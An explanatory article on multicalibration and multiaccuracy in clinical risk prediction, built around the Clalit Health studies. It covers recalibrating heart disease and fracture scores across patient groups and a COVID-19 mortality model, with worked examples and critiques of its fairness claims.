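# Guy Rothblum's work with Clalit Health researchers on multicalibration for clinical risk prediction

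## How accuracy within patient groups is defined, measured and repaired

Multicalibration is a standard for risk prediction that requires predictions to match outcomes at each level of predicted risk within every group on a list of overlapping groups, such as women in their sixties or immigrants on low incomes. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as a safeguard against neglecting some groups when training algorithms; the conference version followed in 2018. Three of the four authors worked at Stanford, and the fourth, Guy Rothblum, was a theoretical computer scientist then at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. The authors are listed alphabetically, as is usual in that field, so the order doesn't indicate who did what.

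Rothblum then took the idea to Clalit Health Services. Health insurance is mandatory in Israel, and Clalit is the largest of a few organisations that both insure their members and treat them. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (Barda, Riesel and colleagues, 2020) puts its membership at about 4.5 million, more than half the population. Clalit's records have been digital since 2000 and only 1–2% of members leave in a year, so researchers can compare a prediction with what happened to the same patient years later.

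Noam Barda and Noa Dagan are the central figures on the clinical side. According to Ben-Gurion University's *About the PIs*, Barda is a public health physician, epidemiologist and computer scientist who did a residency at Clalit, and Dagan is a researcher who takes machine-learning tools from first design into medical practice and is particularly interested in heart disease and osteoporotic fractures. The group's main test of the method covered the same two conditions. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, published in the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association (JAMIA), Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) applied an adapted version of the 2017 algorithm to an established risk score for each condition. The COVID-19 paper is a separate study of a mortality model that Clalit used in care. The two papers share six authors: Barda, Dagan,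 Rothblum, Gal Yona, Ran Balicer and Eitan Bachmat.

### Calibration, ranking and treatment thresholds

A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed rates, so that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the event. Calibration matters most where treatment starts at a fixed level of risk. US guidelines on preventing heart disease tie the decision to start a statin to the patient's estimated 10-year risk, with 7.5% as one of the cut-offs. If a model predicts a 5% risk for a patient whose real risk is 10%, the patient falls below that cut-off and may not get the drug. Overestimating risk sends drugs, scans or hospital beds to people who stand to gain little from them.

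A model can rank patients very well and still make both errors. Statisticians call this ranking ability discrimination and usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Halving every prediction keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same.

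The simplest check on calibration in the JAMIA study is calibration-in-the-large (CITL), a ratio comparing a group's average observed and predicted risk, where 1 is perfect. A CITL near 1 for a whole population can hide errors within groups, because overestimates in one group cancel underestimates in another. *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2019), the abstract of a workshop talk on the same work, reports a heart-disease score with an overall CITL of 1.01 but a CITL above 1.49 in a fifth of the patient groups, meaning that one of the two averages was more than 49% larger than the other.

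According to the abstract, this happens because the developers built the score from data in which such groups were under-represented. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe how it can happen unintentionally. Suppose members of some community repay loans less often on average. A lender's algorithm designed to maximize overall return may distinguish good borrowers from bad ones only outside that community, and give everyone in it the same low score. The score is then correct on average for the community, but its creditworthy members still get no loans.

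### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Write x for a person's predicted risk and p for the true risk, and fix a list of groups and a tolerance a, the largest error one is willing to leave. Multiaccuracy requires, for every group S on the list,

|average of x over S − average of p over S| ≤ a.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this being "accurate in expectation" on every group, and later authors gave it the shorter name. Multicalibration takes each group apart by predicted risk. For every group S and every predicted value v, it requires

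|v − average of p over the members of S with x = v| ≤ a.

The formal definition of multicalibration exempts up to a fraction a of each group's members, since the average outcome is unreliable when only a handful of people share a predicted value. A predictor that is multicalibrated at tolerance a is also multiaccurate at tolerance 2a, because the calibrated part of each group adds at most a to the error of the average and the exempted part adds at most another a.

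A model can satisfy multiaccuracy without being multicalibrated, and in a clinic the difference could be serious. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for half of a patient group and 25% for the other half, while the observed risks are 10% and 20%. The predicted and observed averages are both 15%, so the CITL is exactly 1 and the model satisfies multiaccuracy on this group with no error. But if treatment starts at a predicted risk of 7.5%, the first half goes untreated even though its observed risk of 10% is above the threshold. The model would fail multicalibration because its error is five percentage points among the patients with a predicted risk of 5%.

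Even full calibration within a group can be too coarse if the list of groups is too short. In an extreme case from the 2017 paper, half of a group is certain to have the event and the other half certain not to, and the model predicts 50% for everyone. The model is calibrated on the group because half of its members have the event, but it can't distinguish those who will from those who won't. The fault appears only when the list includes one of the halves. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore want the list to contain every sufficiently large group that some simple rule on the data can pick out, such as any combination of four attributes, sensitive or not. This is why the paper's title includes "computationally-identifiable". The Clalit researchers chose a narrower list, based on protected variables, meaning the attributes whose groups they wanted to check. These were age, sex, ethnicity,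 socioeconomic status and immigration history.

A rival standard, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call balance, requires that people who have the event receive the same average prediction in every group, and likewise those who do not. Other researchers had already proved that, outside degenerate cases, no predictor can be both calibrated and balanced. In their 2017 paper, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues favor calibration, and one argument they give concerns Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. They argue that a company selling genetic predictions should distinguish between individuals within both populations and predict accurately in each, rather than rely on ancestry alone or lower Ashkenazi customers' predicted risks to make error rates match. That seems right for a screening test, but it assumes that the recorded outcomes are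 sound, and they explicitly leave unfair data to other methods. If doctors miss more heart attacks in one group than in another, predictions calibrated to the records will reproduce that gap.

### Correcting group averages

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues present a short method for reaching multiaccuracy as a warm-up for their main algorithm, and credit it to earlier work in complexity theory. Their version starts by predicting one half for everybody, but it can also start from an existing model's predictions. This makes it a form of post-processing, because it adjusts the model's output without retraining the model.

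1. Take the predictions for a set of patients, the outcomes that followed, and a record of which listed groups each patient belongs to. Fix the tolerance a.
2. For each listed group, subtract the average prediction from the average outcome, and call the difference d.
3. If d exceeds a in either direction, add d to the prediction of everyone in the group, cutting off anything that falls below 0 or rises above 1.
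4. Go through the list again, and stop after a full pass with no correction.

The groups overlap, so correcting the predictions for women can make those for older people wrong, and correcting those for older people can make the predictions for women wrong again. The proof that this process eventually stops uses the expected squared error over the whole population, which is the average of (x − p)². Adding d to a person's prediction changes their squared error by 2d(x − p) + d². Within the group, the average of x − p is −d by the definition of d, so the average change is −2d² + d² = −d². If the group makes up a share s of the population, the expected squared error over the population falls by s times d². Cutting off predictions at 0 and 1 can only reduce the error further, because true risks lie in that range.

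If every listed group has a share of at least g, each correction removes more than g × a² from the squared error, because corrections happen only when d exceeds a. The squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so there can be at most 1/(g × a²) corrections. The 2017 proof also allows for some error in the estimated group averages, which changes the bound only by a constant factor.

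Each correction to a group's predictions also makes the predictions more accurate across the population as a whole. For full multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar result, that for any existing model there is a multicalibrated one whose expected squared error is higher by less than 6a.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 patients fall into four cells whose observed risks are exact: 300 young women at 6%, 200 older women at 12%, 200 young men at 8% and 300 older men at 16%. A crude model predicts a 10% risk for everyone. The listed groups are women (observed risk 8.4%), men (12.8%), young patients (6.8%) and older patients (14.4%), and each contains half the patients. The tolerance is half a percentage point.

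The first correction is for women, whose predictions average 10% against 8.4% observed, so each woman's prediction drops by 1.6 points. Each man's prediction then rises by 2.8 points. After these changes, young people's predictions average 10.16% against 6.8% observed, so each drops by 3.36 points, and older people's predictions rise by the same amount. The table shows the predictions after each correction, with the expected squared error, in squared percentage points, in the last column.

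| After correcting | Young women | Older women | Young men | Older men | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 10.00% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 17.20 |
| Women | 8.40% | 8.40% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 15.92 |
| Men | 8.40% | 8.40% | 12.80% | 12.80% | 12.00 |
| Young | 5.04% | 8.40% | 9.44% | 12.80% | 6.36 |
| Older | 5.04% | 11.76% | 9.44% | 16.16% | 0.71 |
| Women again | 5.71% | 12.43% | 9.44% | 16.16% | 0.48 |
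| Men again | 5.71% | 12.43% | 8.77% | 15.49% | 0.26 |
| *Observed risk* | *6%* | *12%* | *8%* | *16%* | |

After the first pass, the average predictions for the age groups are exactly right, but the correction for age has made the averages for each sex wrong again. Women average 7.73% against 8.4% observed, and men are too high by the same 0.67 points. The second pass corrects both. This shifts the age-group averages by only 0.13 points, which is within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops after six corrections. With g at one half and a at 0.005, the general bound is 80,000 corrections. It is that high mostly because it assumes a starting error of 1. With the actual starting error of 0.00172, the bound drops to 137.

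The predictions are less accurate for young men, who were not listed as a group. Their predicted risk ends at 8.77%, against an observed 8%. The correction for men had earlier raised it to 12.8%, further from the observed rate than it was at the start, even as the error across the whole population fell. More passes would hardly help, because even with a tolerance of zero the prediction for young men would settle at 8.6%. The algorithm can only add one amount for sex and another for age, so the predicted gap between men and women has to be the same at every age. In these data the actual gap is two percentage points among the young and four among the older, and the best compromise is three.

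One remedy is to list the intersections themselves as groups. If young men are on the list, a single correction brings their predicted risk to 8%. *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* reports that the team crossed its five protected variables and obtained hundreds of such intersections. Dividing patients this finely makes the groups small. If the true risk is 8%, the observed rate in a random sample of 200 people has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. That is more than twice the error the algorithm left for young men, so a correction based on such a sample could easily make their predictions less accurate. In a sample of 5,000, the standard error is about 0.4 points. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, gives 5,000 as the minimum group size in the JAMIA study.

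Multicalibration is another remedy, and it doesn't require changing the list of groups. It checks accuracy at each level of predicted risk within each listed group. In the group "men", only young men have predictions near 8.77%. Their observed risk is 8%, so the check would detect an error of 0.77 points, which exceeds the tolerance.

### Correcting by level of predicted risk

The main algorithm of the 2017 paper divides the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow bins and sorts the people in each listed group into categories by the bin their predictions fall in. If a category is large enough and its average prediction is too far from the actual rate, the algorithm shifts the predictions in that category only. In the earlier example of one group in two halves, it would raise the 5% predictions to 10% and lower the 25% predictions to 20%. The group-average algorithm would change neither, since the group's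 average is already right.

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, a 2025 study of hospital data, gives a medical example. It sorted predictions into intervals such as 0 to 10% and required the average error in each interval, within each group, to be at most one percentage point. It ignored any combination of group and interval that contained less than 0.1% of the sample.

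With the finer check, the algorithm may need more corrections, though the same squared-error argument proves that it stops. A category may be a small part of a group, so each correction may reduce the squared error less. If the bins are as wide as the tolerance, the worst-case number of corrections grows as 1/(g × a⁴) instead of 1/(g × a²), a 10,000-fold increase at a tolerance of one percentage point.

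Checking the categories also poses a statistical problem. The groups on the list are fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes, so one sample can be used to check them all. The categories, however, depend on the current predictions, which earlier corrections have already adjusted using the same outcomes. An algorithm that repeatedly uses one sample this way can end up fitting chance patterns in it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this by limiting the algorithm's access to the data. The algorithm submits its current average for a category and receives only confirmation that it is close enough or, if it is not, a slightly blurred version of the right answer. They borrow the blurring from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing any individual, and use it to prove that the corrections hold for people outside the sample. The proof still requires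 far more data than the group-average version does.

### Which version Clalit used

In the COVID-19 paper, Barda and colleagues say they used a "multicalibration algorithm" and cite Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, but the procedure they describe is multiaccuracy. It adjusts the predictions in each group until the group's average matches its target, and repeats until no group is off by more than a tolerance. They could hardly have used multicalibration, because when they built the model they had no individual COVID-19 outcomes. They had only published death rates by age and by sex, and a death rate for a whole age group doesn't show how risk varies within the group.

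For the heart disease and fracture scores, the team had individual outcomes, so correction by level of predicted risk was at least possible. *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* calls the method "an adapted version" of the 2017 algorithm but does not explain the adaptation. The best clue is in a later paper from the same circle, *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (2025). In it, Kapash, Barda and colleagues, including Dagan, Balicer and 2017 co-author Omer Reingold, write that "multiaccuracy was previously demonstrated to improve subpopulation calibration in medical prediction models", and then apply an adaptation of multiaccuracy. They are very probably referring to the heart disease and fracture study, published in JAMIA. If so, both Clalit papers corrected group averages, and neither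 has the stronger guarantee that the word multicalibration implies.

In the JAMIA results, CITL compares the same two averages that the algorithm is designed to equalise, so it improves almost automatically on the patients used for the correction. The informative test is on other patients, and according to the 2026 review, the team withheld 30% of its patients from the recalibration algorithm. The researchers also measured the calibration slope, which captures whether observed risk rises in step with predicted risk. Matching the averages does not guarantee a good slope. The 2017 group-average algorithm applies the same total shift to two patients who belong to all the same groups, so the gap between their predictions does not change unless a prediction hits 0 or 1.

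## Heart disease and fracture scores tested on a million Clalit patients

In the JAMIA study, published online in November 2020, Barda and colleagues corrected two scores that doctors already used. The Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary disease, based on age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. FRAX estimates the ten-year risk of a fracture from osteoporosis, based on age, sex, body mass index and risk factors such as earlier fractures and steroid treatment.

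The study was retrospective. The researchers chose a past date, calculated each patient's scores as of that date, and compared them with the events in Clalit's records after it. No doctor acted on the corrected predictions. The PCE population had 1,021,041 patients aged 40 to 79, and the FRAX population had 1,116,324 aged 50 to 90, so many people were probably in both.

Before looking at any groups, the team adjusted both scores to the local population. The PCE's developers had fitted separate equations for Black women, white women, Black men and white men in the United States, and there was no reason to expect the resulting risk estimates to match Israeli risks. In an earlier comparison of fracture scores, Clalit researchers had found that FRAX ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.815 for hip fractures, but required calibration before use. After the adjustment, the overall CITL was 1.01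 for the PCE and 0.99 for FRAX, which mostly shows that the adjustment worked. A health system adopting a foreign score would normally make this adjustment anyway, so the study measured what further correction for groups adds.

There were good reasons to expect errors within the groups. Neither score uses socioeconomic status or immigration history, so a poor immigrant and a wealthy patient born in Israel get the same prediction if their other details match, even if their risks differ. The PCE do use race, but distinguishing Black from white Americans does little to describe Israel's ethnic groups.

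### Results before and after correction

The population sizes appear in the journal article's abstract, and the figures in the table come from the more detailed December 2019 workshop abstract. A fifth of the groups had a CITL below the value in the first row, and another fifth had a CITL above the value in the second row.

| | PCE before | PCE after | FRAX before | FRAX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
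| 20th percentile of group CITL | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 80th percentile of group CITL | 1.49 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| Change in variance of group CITL | | −98.8% | | −95.7% |
| Change in overall AUROC | | +0.12% | | +0.31% |

In the journal article, Barda and colleagues report the same fall in variance for the PCE but a 94.3% fall for FRAX. They evidently revised at least one FRAX figure between the two versions, so the other FRAX figures in the table may also have changed slightly.

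The improvements are very large, but less dramatic than the falls in variance make them sound, because variance squares each group's distance from the average. A 98.8% fall in variance is an 89% fall in the standard deviation, and a 94.3% fall in variance is a 76% fall. The distance between the percentiles shrank similarly, by 85% for the PCE (from 0.68 to 0.10) and by 79% for FRAX (from 0.38 to 0.08).

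If the 5,000-patient minimum applied before the team withheld 30% of its patients, the smallest groups had about 1,500 withheld patients. At a risk of 8%, a group that size would have about 120 events, and chance alone would typically move its CITL by about 9%. Groups with a lower risk would vary more. But under the original scores, a fifth of the groups had a CITL more than 49% above 1, which is far too much for chance to explain in groups of that size and risk. After correction, a CITL of 1.07 in a small group could easily be noise, and trying to correct it further might make the predictions worse.

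The percentiles also count every group equally, whether it contains 5,000 patients or 50,000, so the fifth of groups with predictions this far off may not contain a fifth of the patients. If the worst errors were mostly in small groups, the share of patients was smaller. This seems likely, because the researchers attribute the errors to under-representation in the development data.

The AUROC barely changed, although the predictions for many groups shifted substantially. One would expect this if differences within groups are much larger than those between groups. A 75-year-old smoker with high blood pressure ranks above a healthy 45-year-old before and after almost any plausible correction.

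Clalit had an unusually large amount of data. *When is multicalibration postprocessing necessary*, a 2024 conference paper, includes the Clalit work among applications that test only "one-off datasets or examples" and do not examine how the methods perform with realistically limited samples. The objection is fair, because a group of 5,000 was about 0.5% of the PCE population but would be 5% in a health system with 100,000 eligible patients, and many of the intersections that Clalit could correct would be too small to use there. Kapash and colleagues later took up the separate problem of whether the corrections hold when the population changes.

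### Errors near a treatment threshold

The effect on treatment depends on whether CITL is observed risk divided by predicted risk or the reverse, which neither abstract specifies. A CITL of 1.49 means that predictions for the group are about a third too low under the first definition and 49% too high under the second.

The table shows both cases for a patient whose predicted risk is 7.5%, one of the US cut-offs for statins. It assumes the score is wrong by the same factor at every level of risk within the patient's group.

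| CITL of the patient's group | Actual risk if CITL is observed ÷ predicted | Actual risk if CITL is predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49 (before) | 11.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.81 (before) | 6.1% | 9.3% |
| 1.07 (after) | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.97 (after) | 7.3% | 7.7% |

If CITL is observed risk divided by predicted risk, patients in the group with a CITL of 1.49 are undertreated, because those with predictions between 5.0% and 7.5% fall below the cut-off although their actual risks are above it. If CITL is predicted risk divided by observed risk, the same group is overtreated, because patients with predictions between 7.5% and 11.2% have actual risks below the cut-off. Either way, the original PCE underestimated risk by at least 19% in a fifth of the groups and overestimated it by more than 20% in another fifth. After correction, errors at the same percentiles are at most half a percentage point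 for this patient.

But real errors needn't be proportional. A group can have a CITL of 1 and still have wrong predictions at the cut-off, as the earlier example of 5% and 25% predictions showed. The figures in the abstracts are for whole groups, so they can't rule this out. A doctor deciding about statins would want to know the observed risk among patients in each group whose predicted risk is close to 7.5%.

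### Using protected variables to set predictions

Barda and colleagues conclude that their method "increases fairness and equality". But the corrected scores depend on a patient's ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, which many people think a fair algorithm should ignore. Two patients with the same cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking habits can now get different predictions, and one may be offered a statin while the other is not.

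Excluding protected attributes such as socioeconomic status from a risk score can hurt the people the exclusion is meant to protect. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have identical measurements, but the actual risk is 10% in the poorer group and 4% in the richer one. A score that ignores socioeconomic status can do no better than 7% for everybody. With a cut-off of 7.5%, nobody gets a statin, including the poorer patients, whose risk is above the cut-off. A score that uses socioeconomic status gives the two groups 10% and 4%, and the poorer patients get treatment. Researchers who examined fairness rules in healthcare and criminal justice similarly concluded that forbidding the use of protected attributes often makes outcomes worse for marginalised groups, and can leave every group worse off.

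This argument is most convincing when a better prediction helps the patient get care or support, and less so when a high predicted risk brings a penalty, such as a higher insurance premium. For statins and osteoporosis treatment, the case for using the attributes seems strong, provided the group differences are real and clinics record the attributes reliably.

The American Heart Association introduced PREVENT in 2023 as the successor to the PCE. Unlike the PCE, PREVENT leaves out race, and it adds a measure of kidney function. Leaving out race need not cause errors by ethnic group, since other inputs may account for the differences, but it makes checking for them more important. A clinic that switches to PREVENT could run the same algorithm on it, but could not reuse corrections calculated for the PCE, because each correction is the gap between the outcomes and one particular score's predictions.

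### Calibration and unequal error rates

Another common standard, equalized odds, compares errors after a cut-off has turned predictions into decisions. It requires every group to have the same false negative rate (the share of people with an event who scored below the cut-off) and the same false positive rate (the share of people without an event who scored above it).

Correcting calibration does not bring these rates together and may widen the gap between them. Suppose a score gives every patient in two groups the correct risk. In group A, half the patients have a risk of 5% and half a risk of 10%. In group B, half have a risk of 5% and half a risk of 30%. With a cut-off of 7.5%, the score misses a third of the events in group A but only a seventh of those in group B, because patients above the cut-off have a lower risk in group A. To reduce group A's false negative rate to a seventh, doctors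 would have to treat more than half of its 5% patients, while leaving patients with the same risk in group B untreated.

Researchers in the United States tested this trade-off on a model similar to the PCE. They pooled records of 25,619 people from six heart studies and divided them by sex and by whether they were Black. They compared three versions of the model: an uncorrected one, one recalibrated separately in each group, and one trained to make error rates more similar across the groups. For each version, they measured the observed risk of people whose predicted risk was at the two statin cut-offs, 7.5% and 20%.

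Recalibration made predictions of 7.5% more accurate in all four groups. Across the whole population, the observed risk among patients given that prediction was 6.3% before recalibration and 7.6% after. But with 7.5% as the cut-off, false negative rates varied more between groups after recalibration, and their standard deviation rose from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points.

At a predicted risk of 20%, recalibration made the predictions worse for some groups. Among Black men with that prediction, the observed risk was about 17% before recalibration and about 27% after, though the second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 19% to 40%. The researchers suggest that the small sample caused this, since they had only 2,562 people for recalibrating all four groups and few of those were at high risk. Clalit had about 715,000 patients for correcting the PCE, if it used everyone it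 didn't set aside. This problem is therefore less of a concern for the Clalit study, but the US result shows why accuracy at one cut-off is poor evidence of accuracy at another.

The equalized-odds model narrowed the gap in false positive rates at 7.5%, from a standard deviation of 9.4 points to 5.4, but seriously worsened calibration. Observed risk was about 4% among people with a predicted risk of 7.5%, and about 44% among those with a predicted risk of 20%. The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.822 compared with 0.827 for the uncorrected model.

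The researchers prefer recalibration because guideline committees used clinical trials to set the cut-offs at the risk where a statin's expected benefit outweighs its side effects. If a model underestimates risk in one group, people in that group must in effect reach a higher actual risk than everyone else before treatment begins. Equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, can create this problem, and unequal error rates alone do not show that anyone received the wrong treatment.

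For statins, this seems the better argument, but it assumes that patients at the same risk benefit equally from treatment in every group. If poorer patients are less able to keep taking a drug, for instance, the right cut-off for them may differ, and even perfect calibration could not determine each group's cut-off. The researchers acknowledge that guideline thresholds often neglect such social effects.

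### When the records are biased

The fairness claim is weakest where Clalit's records of patient outcomes are wrong. The corrections and the later check both rely on these records, so a bias in them would affect both, and testing on withheld patients would not reveal it.

Suppose the actual risk of a heart attack is 10% in two groups, and a score correctly predicts 10% for everybody. Doctors record nine out of ten heart attacks in the first group but only six out of ten in the second, perhaps because its members see a doctor less often or describe their symptoms in a second language. The recorded risks are then 9% and 6%, and the algorithm would lower the correct predictions to match. The CITL would be exactly 1 in both groups, but patients in the second group would drop below the 7.5% cut-off because doctors had missed more of that group's heart attacks.

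Some forms of this problem are less likely in Clalit's records, since everyone in the study was insured and few members leave. People also usually go to hospital for heart attacks and hip fractures. But FRAX also covers spinal fractures, which often go undiagnosed, and doctors may examine one insured group more thoroughly than another. If events are recorded less completely for one group, accurate predictions of recorded events are weaker evidence of fairness.

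Treatment during the follow-up can also distort the corrections. Statins prevent some heart attacks, so a group whose members often take them will have fewer events than it would without treatment. An algorithm that matches predictions to those events will lower the group's predicted risks, and a doctor using the new predictions may conclude that its members don't need statins. Researchers can reduce this problem by excluding people who are already taking statins when the data begin, as the US team did, but people who start treatment later still affect the results.

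Rothblum later worked on a related theoretical problem with Cynthia Dwork and Omer Reingold. In *From the Real Towards the Ideal* (2023), they consider outcomes such as repaying a loan or succeeding in a job, which depend partly on an environment that treats groups unequally. They ask when someone with only real-world data can predict what would happen in a better world. Their approach requires a rule for converting real-world probabilities into better-world ones, which the data alone cannot supply, and they characterise the rules for which such predictions can be learned. In the heart-attack example, someone who knew from another source that doctors had recorded only six in ten events could divide the recorded risk of 6% by 0.6 to recover the actual 10%.

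Predicting the risk patients would have in a better world can also be the wrong aim for treatment decisions. If a group has more heart attacks because its members are poor or breathe polluted air, their risk would be lower in a fairer world, but they need statins now. Lowering their predictions to that level would deny them treatment because of the disadvantage that raised their risk. A clinic should therefore correct for events that doctors failed to record, but not for events that an unjust environment caused.

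## The COVID-19 mortality model that Clalit used from March 2020

The corrections to the heart disease and fracture scores relied on years of recorded outcomes. In early March 2020, Clalit had no recorded outcomes for COVID-19, but it wanted to know which members were most likely to die if infected so that it could warn them and decide who should get scarce tests and hospital beds.

Barda and colleagues first ranked Clalit's members by their risk of a similar illness, for which they did have data. They then shifted the predictions to match the case-fatality rates (CFRs) that China had published for COVID-19. A CFR is the share of diagnosed patients who die of the disease.

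### Ranking members by a related illness

The substitute outcome was a hospital stay for pneumonia, influenza, another respiratory infection or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The team assumed that people prone to these illnesses would also be prone to severe COVID-19. They took members' records as of 1 June 2018 and identified who had such a stay in the following year. They left out children under ten, who often become seriously ill from other respiratory infections but very rarely died of COVID-19.

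To choose the inputs, the team trained a first model on about 15,000 candidate features from the records of a million randomly selected members. Clinicians reviewed the 30 most informative features, kept those that made medical sense, and added conditions that early reports had linked to severe COVID-19. The final list had 24 features, including age, chronic illnesses, previous hospital stays, ambulance rides and laboratory results.

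The researchers then built the final baseline model on a different random sample of 1,050,000 members, with 30% set aside for testing. They used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. Over the year, 11,718 people in the sample (1.1%) had the outcome. In the test set, the model's AUROC was 0.820 and its predictions were close to the observed risks.

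The model also treats a missing laboratory result as information, since doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about. Barda and colleagues therefore warn other health systems not to fill in missing values before using the model. Missing results were common in the later validation, where 84% of the COVID-19 patients had no result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation.

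Seven of the features were laboratory tests, and other researchers later linked most of them to severe COVID-19. Those links are some evidence that the substitute outcome was a good choice, but the team could not have known about them in March.

### Importing death rates from China

The Chinese figures covered 44,672 confirmed patients up to 11 February 2020. The case fatality rate rose from 0.2% among people in their twenties to 14.8% among those aged 80 and over, and was 2.8% for men and 1.7% for women. The figures did not include rates for combinations of age and sex, such as men in their seventies.

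A death rate for all men depends on how old the men are, so the team could not apply the Chinese rate directly to Israel's younger population. They fitted a linear probability model, which treats a person's risk as one amount for age plus another for sex. To fit it, they needed only the published rates and statistics on how age and sex overlap in China's population. They then recalculated the rates for Israel's mix of ages and sexes.

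This method assumes that being male adds the same number of percentage points to the risk of death at every age. The overall gap was 1.1 points. Applied to people in their twenties, whose average risk was 0.2%, that gap would give women a negative risk of death. Such impossible values don't show up in averages over whole groups, but the distortion remains. Barda and colleagues call the method coarse and acknowledge that it could cause significant bias if two populations differ enough.

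The CFR also varied within China. It was 2.9% in Hubei, where the outbreak began, and 0.4% elsewhere, a difference that age and sex are unlikely to explain. Overwhelmed hospitals raise a CFR, and so does failing to diagnose mild cases. In March, nobody could know whether Israel's CFR would be closer to Hubei's or to that of the rest of China.

The team applied the baseline model to all members over the age of ten, using their records as of 1 February 2020. They then ran the group-average correction until the average prediction for every age and sex group was within 1% of its target, presumably meaning one percentage point. The largest corrections raised the predictions for older people. The 1% tolerance is loose for younger people. The Chinese rates were below 0.5% for every age group under 50, so a group's average prediction could be several times too high and still be within the tolerance.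 Such errors matter little because the decisions start at a predicted risk of 5%.

The algorithm was designed to protect under-represented groups, but this study used it to import outside statistics. The correction used only age and sex, so the results do not show how accurate the model was by ethnicity, income or immigration history. The team had also planned to match death rates for people with particular illnesses, but dropped this because they doubted the quality of the Chinese data. Information on other illnesses was missing for 53% of the confirmed patients, and the team found no other representative source.

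### Validation on Clalit's first patients

In July 2020, Barda and colleagues tested the predictions on all 4,179 members diagnosed by 16 April. Every patient had at least 13 weeks of follow-up, by which time nearly all deaths had occurred. Of these patients, 143 (3.4%) died. The AUROC was 0.943, with a 95% interval from 0.926 to 0.956.

This is very good discrimination, but the 24 features and two modelling steps improved only slightly on age alone. Ranking patients only by their decade of age gives an AUROC of about 0.926, calculated from the paper's counts of patients and deaths in each age group. A detailed model could still be useful for finding frail people among the young and robust people among the old, but showing that would require the AUROC within age groups, which the article does not give.

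The uncorrected baseline model greatly underestimated the risk of death from COVID-19, and the correction brought its predictions considerably closer to the observed risks. The table also compares the original rates imported from China, by age, with the outcomes of Clalit's patients.

| Age | Chinese CFR | Clalit patients | Deaths expected at Chinese CFR | Deaths observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 0.2–0.4% | 2,579 | 7 | 4 |
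| 50–59 | 1.3% | 512 | 7 | 1 |
| 60–69 | 3.6% | 526 | 19 | 21 |
| 70–79 | 8.0% | 284 | 23 | 30 |
| 80 and over | 14.8% | 278 | 41 | 87 |

Chinese death rates from the first weeks of the pandemic imply about 55 deaths below the age of 80, and 56 occurred. But at 80 and over, the death rate was 31%, more than twice the Chinese rate. One likely reason is that the Chinese count stopped while many patients were still ill. Clalit's infected patients may also have been frailer than other members of the same age, for instance if the virus had spread in nursing homes.

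The model could allow for some of this frailty, so its predictions for these patients may have averaged more than 14.8%, but they probably still fell well short of 31%. The published calibration plot covers 95% of the predictions. If the missing 5% are the highest, the plot leaves out many of the patients for whom this error would be largest. The error would rarely have changed a decision, since most patients over 80 were probably above the cut-offs anyway, but it would matter if a doctor used the prediction to tell an 85-year-old their risk.

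### Comparison with simpler rules

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published criteria for high risk. They covered anyone aged 65 or over, nursing home residents, and people with at least one of several conditions, such as diabetes, severe obesity or chronic lung disease. These criteria put a 30-year-old with diabetes in the same category as a 90-year-old with heart failure.

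With a cut-off of 5% predicted risk, Clalit's model flagged 15% of the validation patients. They included 88% of those who died, and 20% of those flagged died. The CDC criteria flagged 40% of patients and included 98% of those who died, but only 8% of those flagged died. The table restates these results per 1,000 infected patients, of whom about 34 died. It also gives results for the model with a 10% cut-off and, calculated from the age breakdown, for a rule that flags everyone aged 70 or over.

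| Rule | Patients flagged | Deaths among them | Deaths missed | Flagged patients who survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, risk of 10% or more | 80 | 24 | 10 | 56 |
| Model, risk of 5% or more | 150 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Aged 70 or over | 134 | 28 | 6 | 106 |
| CDC criteria | 400 | 33 | 1 | 367 |

Compared with the model's 5% cut-off, the CDC criteria flag 250 more patients, including about three more of those who died, or roughly one death for every 75 extra people flagged. Whether that is wasteful, as Barda and colleagues argue, depends on what happens to the people flagged. It would be worth sending 75 unnecessary text messages to warn one person who would otherwise die, but 75 unnecessary hospital stays could fill beds that sicker patients need. The researchers' better argument is that a list of criteria offers only one cut-off, whereas a clinic with predicted risks can choose a cut-off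 to suit the number of calls or beds it can manage.

Net benefit expresses this trade-off as a single number. It is the number of deaths among flagged patients minus a penalty for each flagged patient who survives. The cut-off sets the penalty. Someone willing to act at a 5% risk accepts 19 unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so the penalty is 1/19 of a point per survivor. At this cut-off, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is about 24 for the model, 14 for the CDC criteria and 22 for the age rule, which needs no computer.

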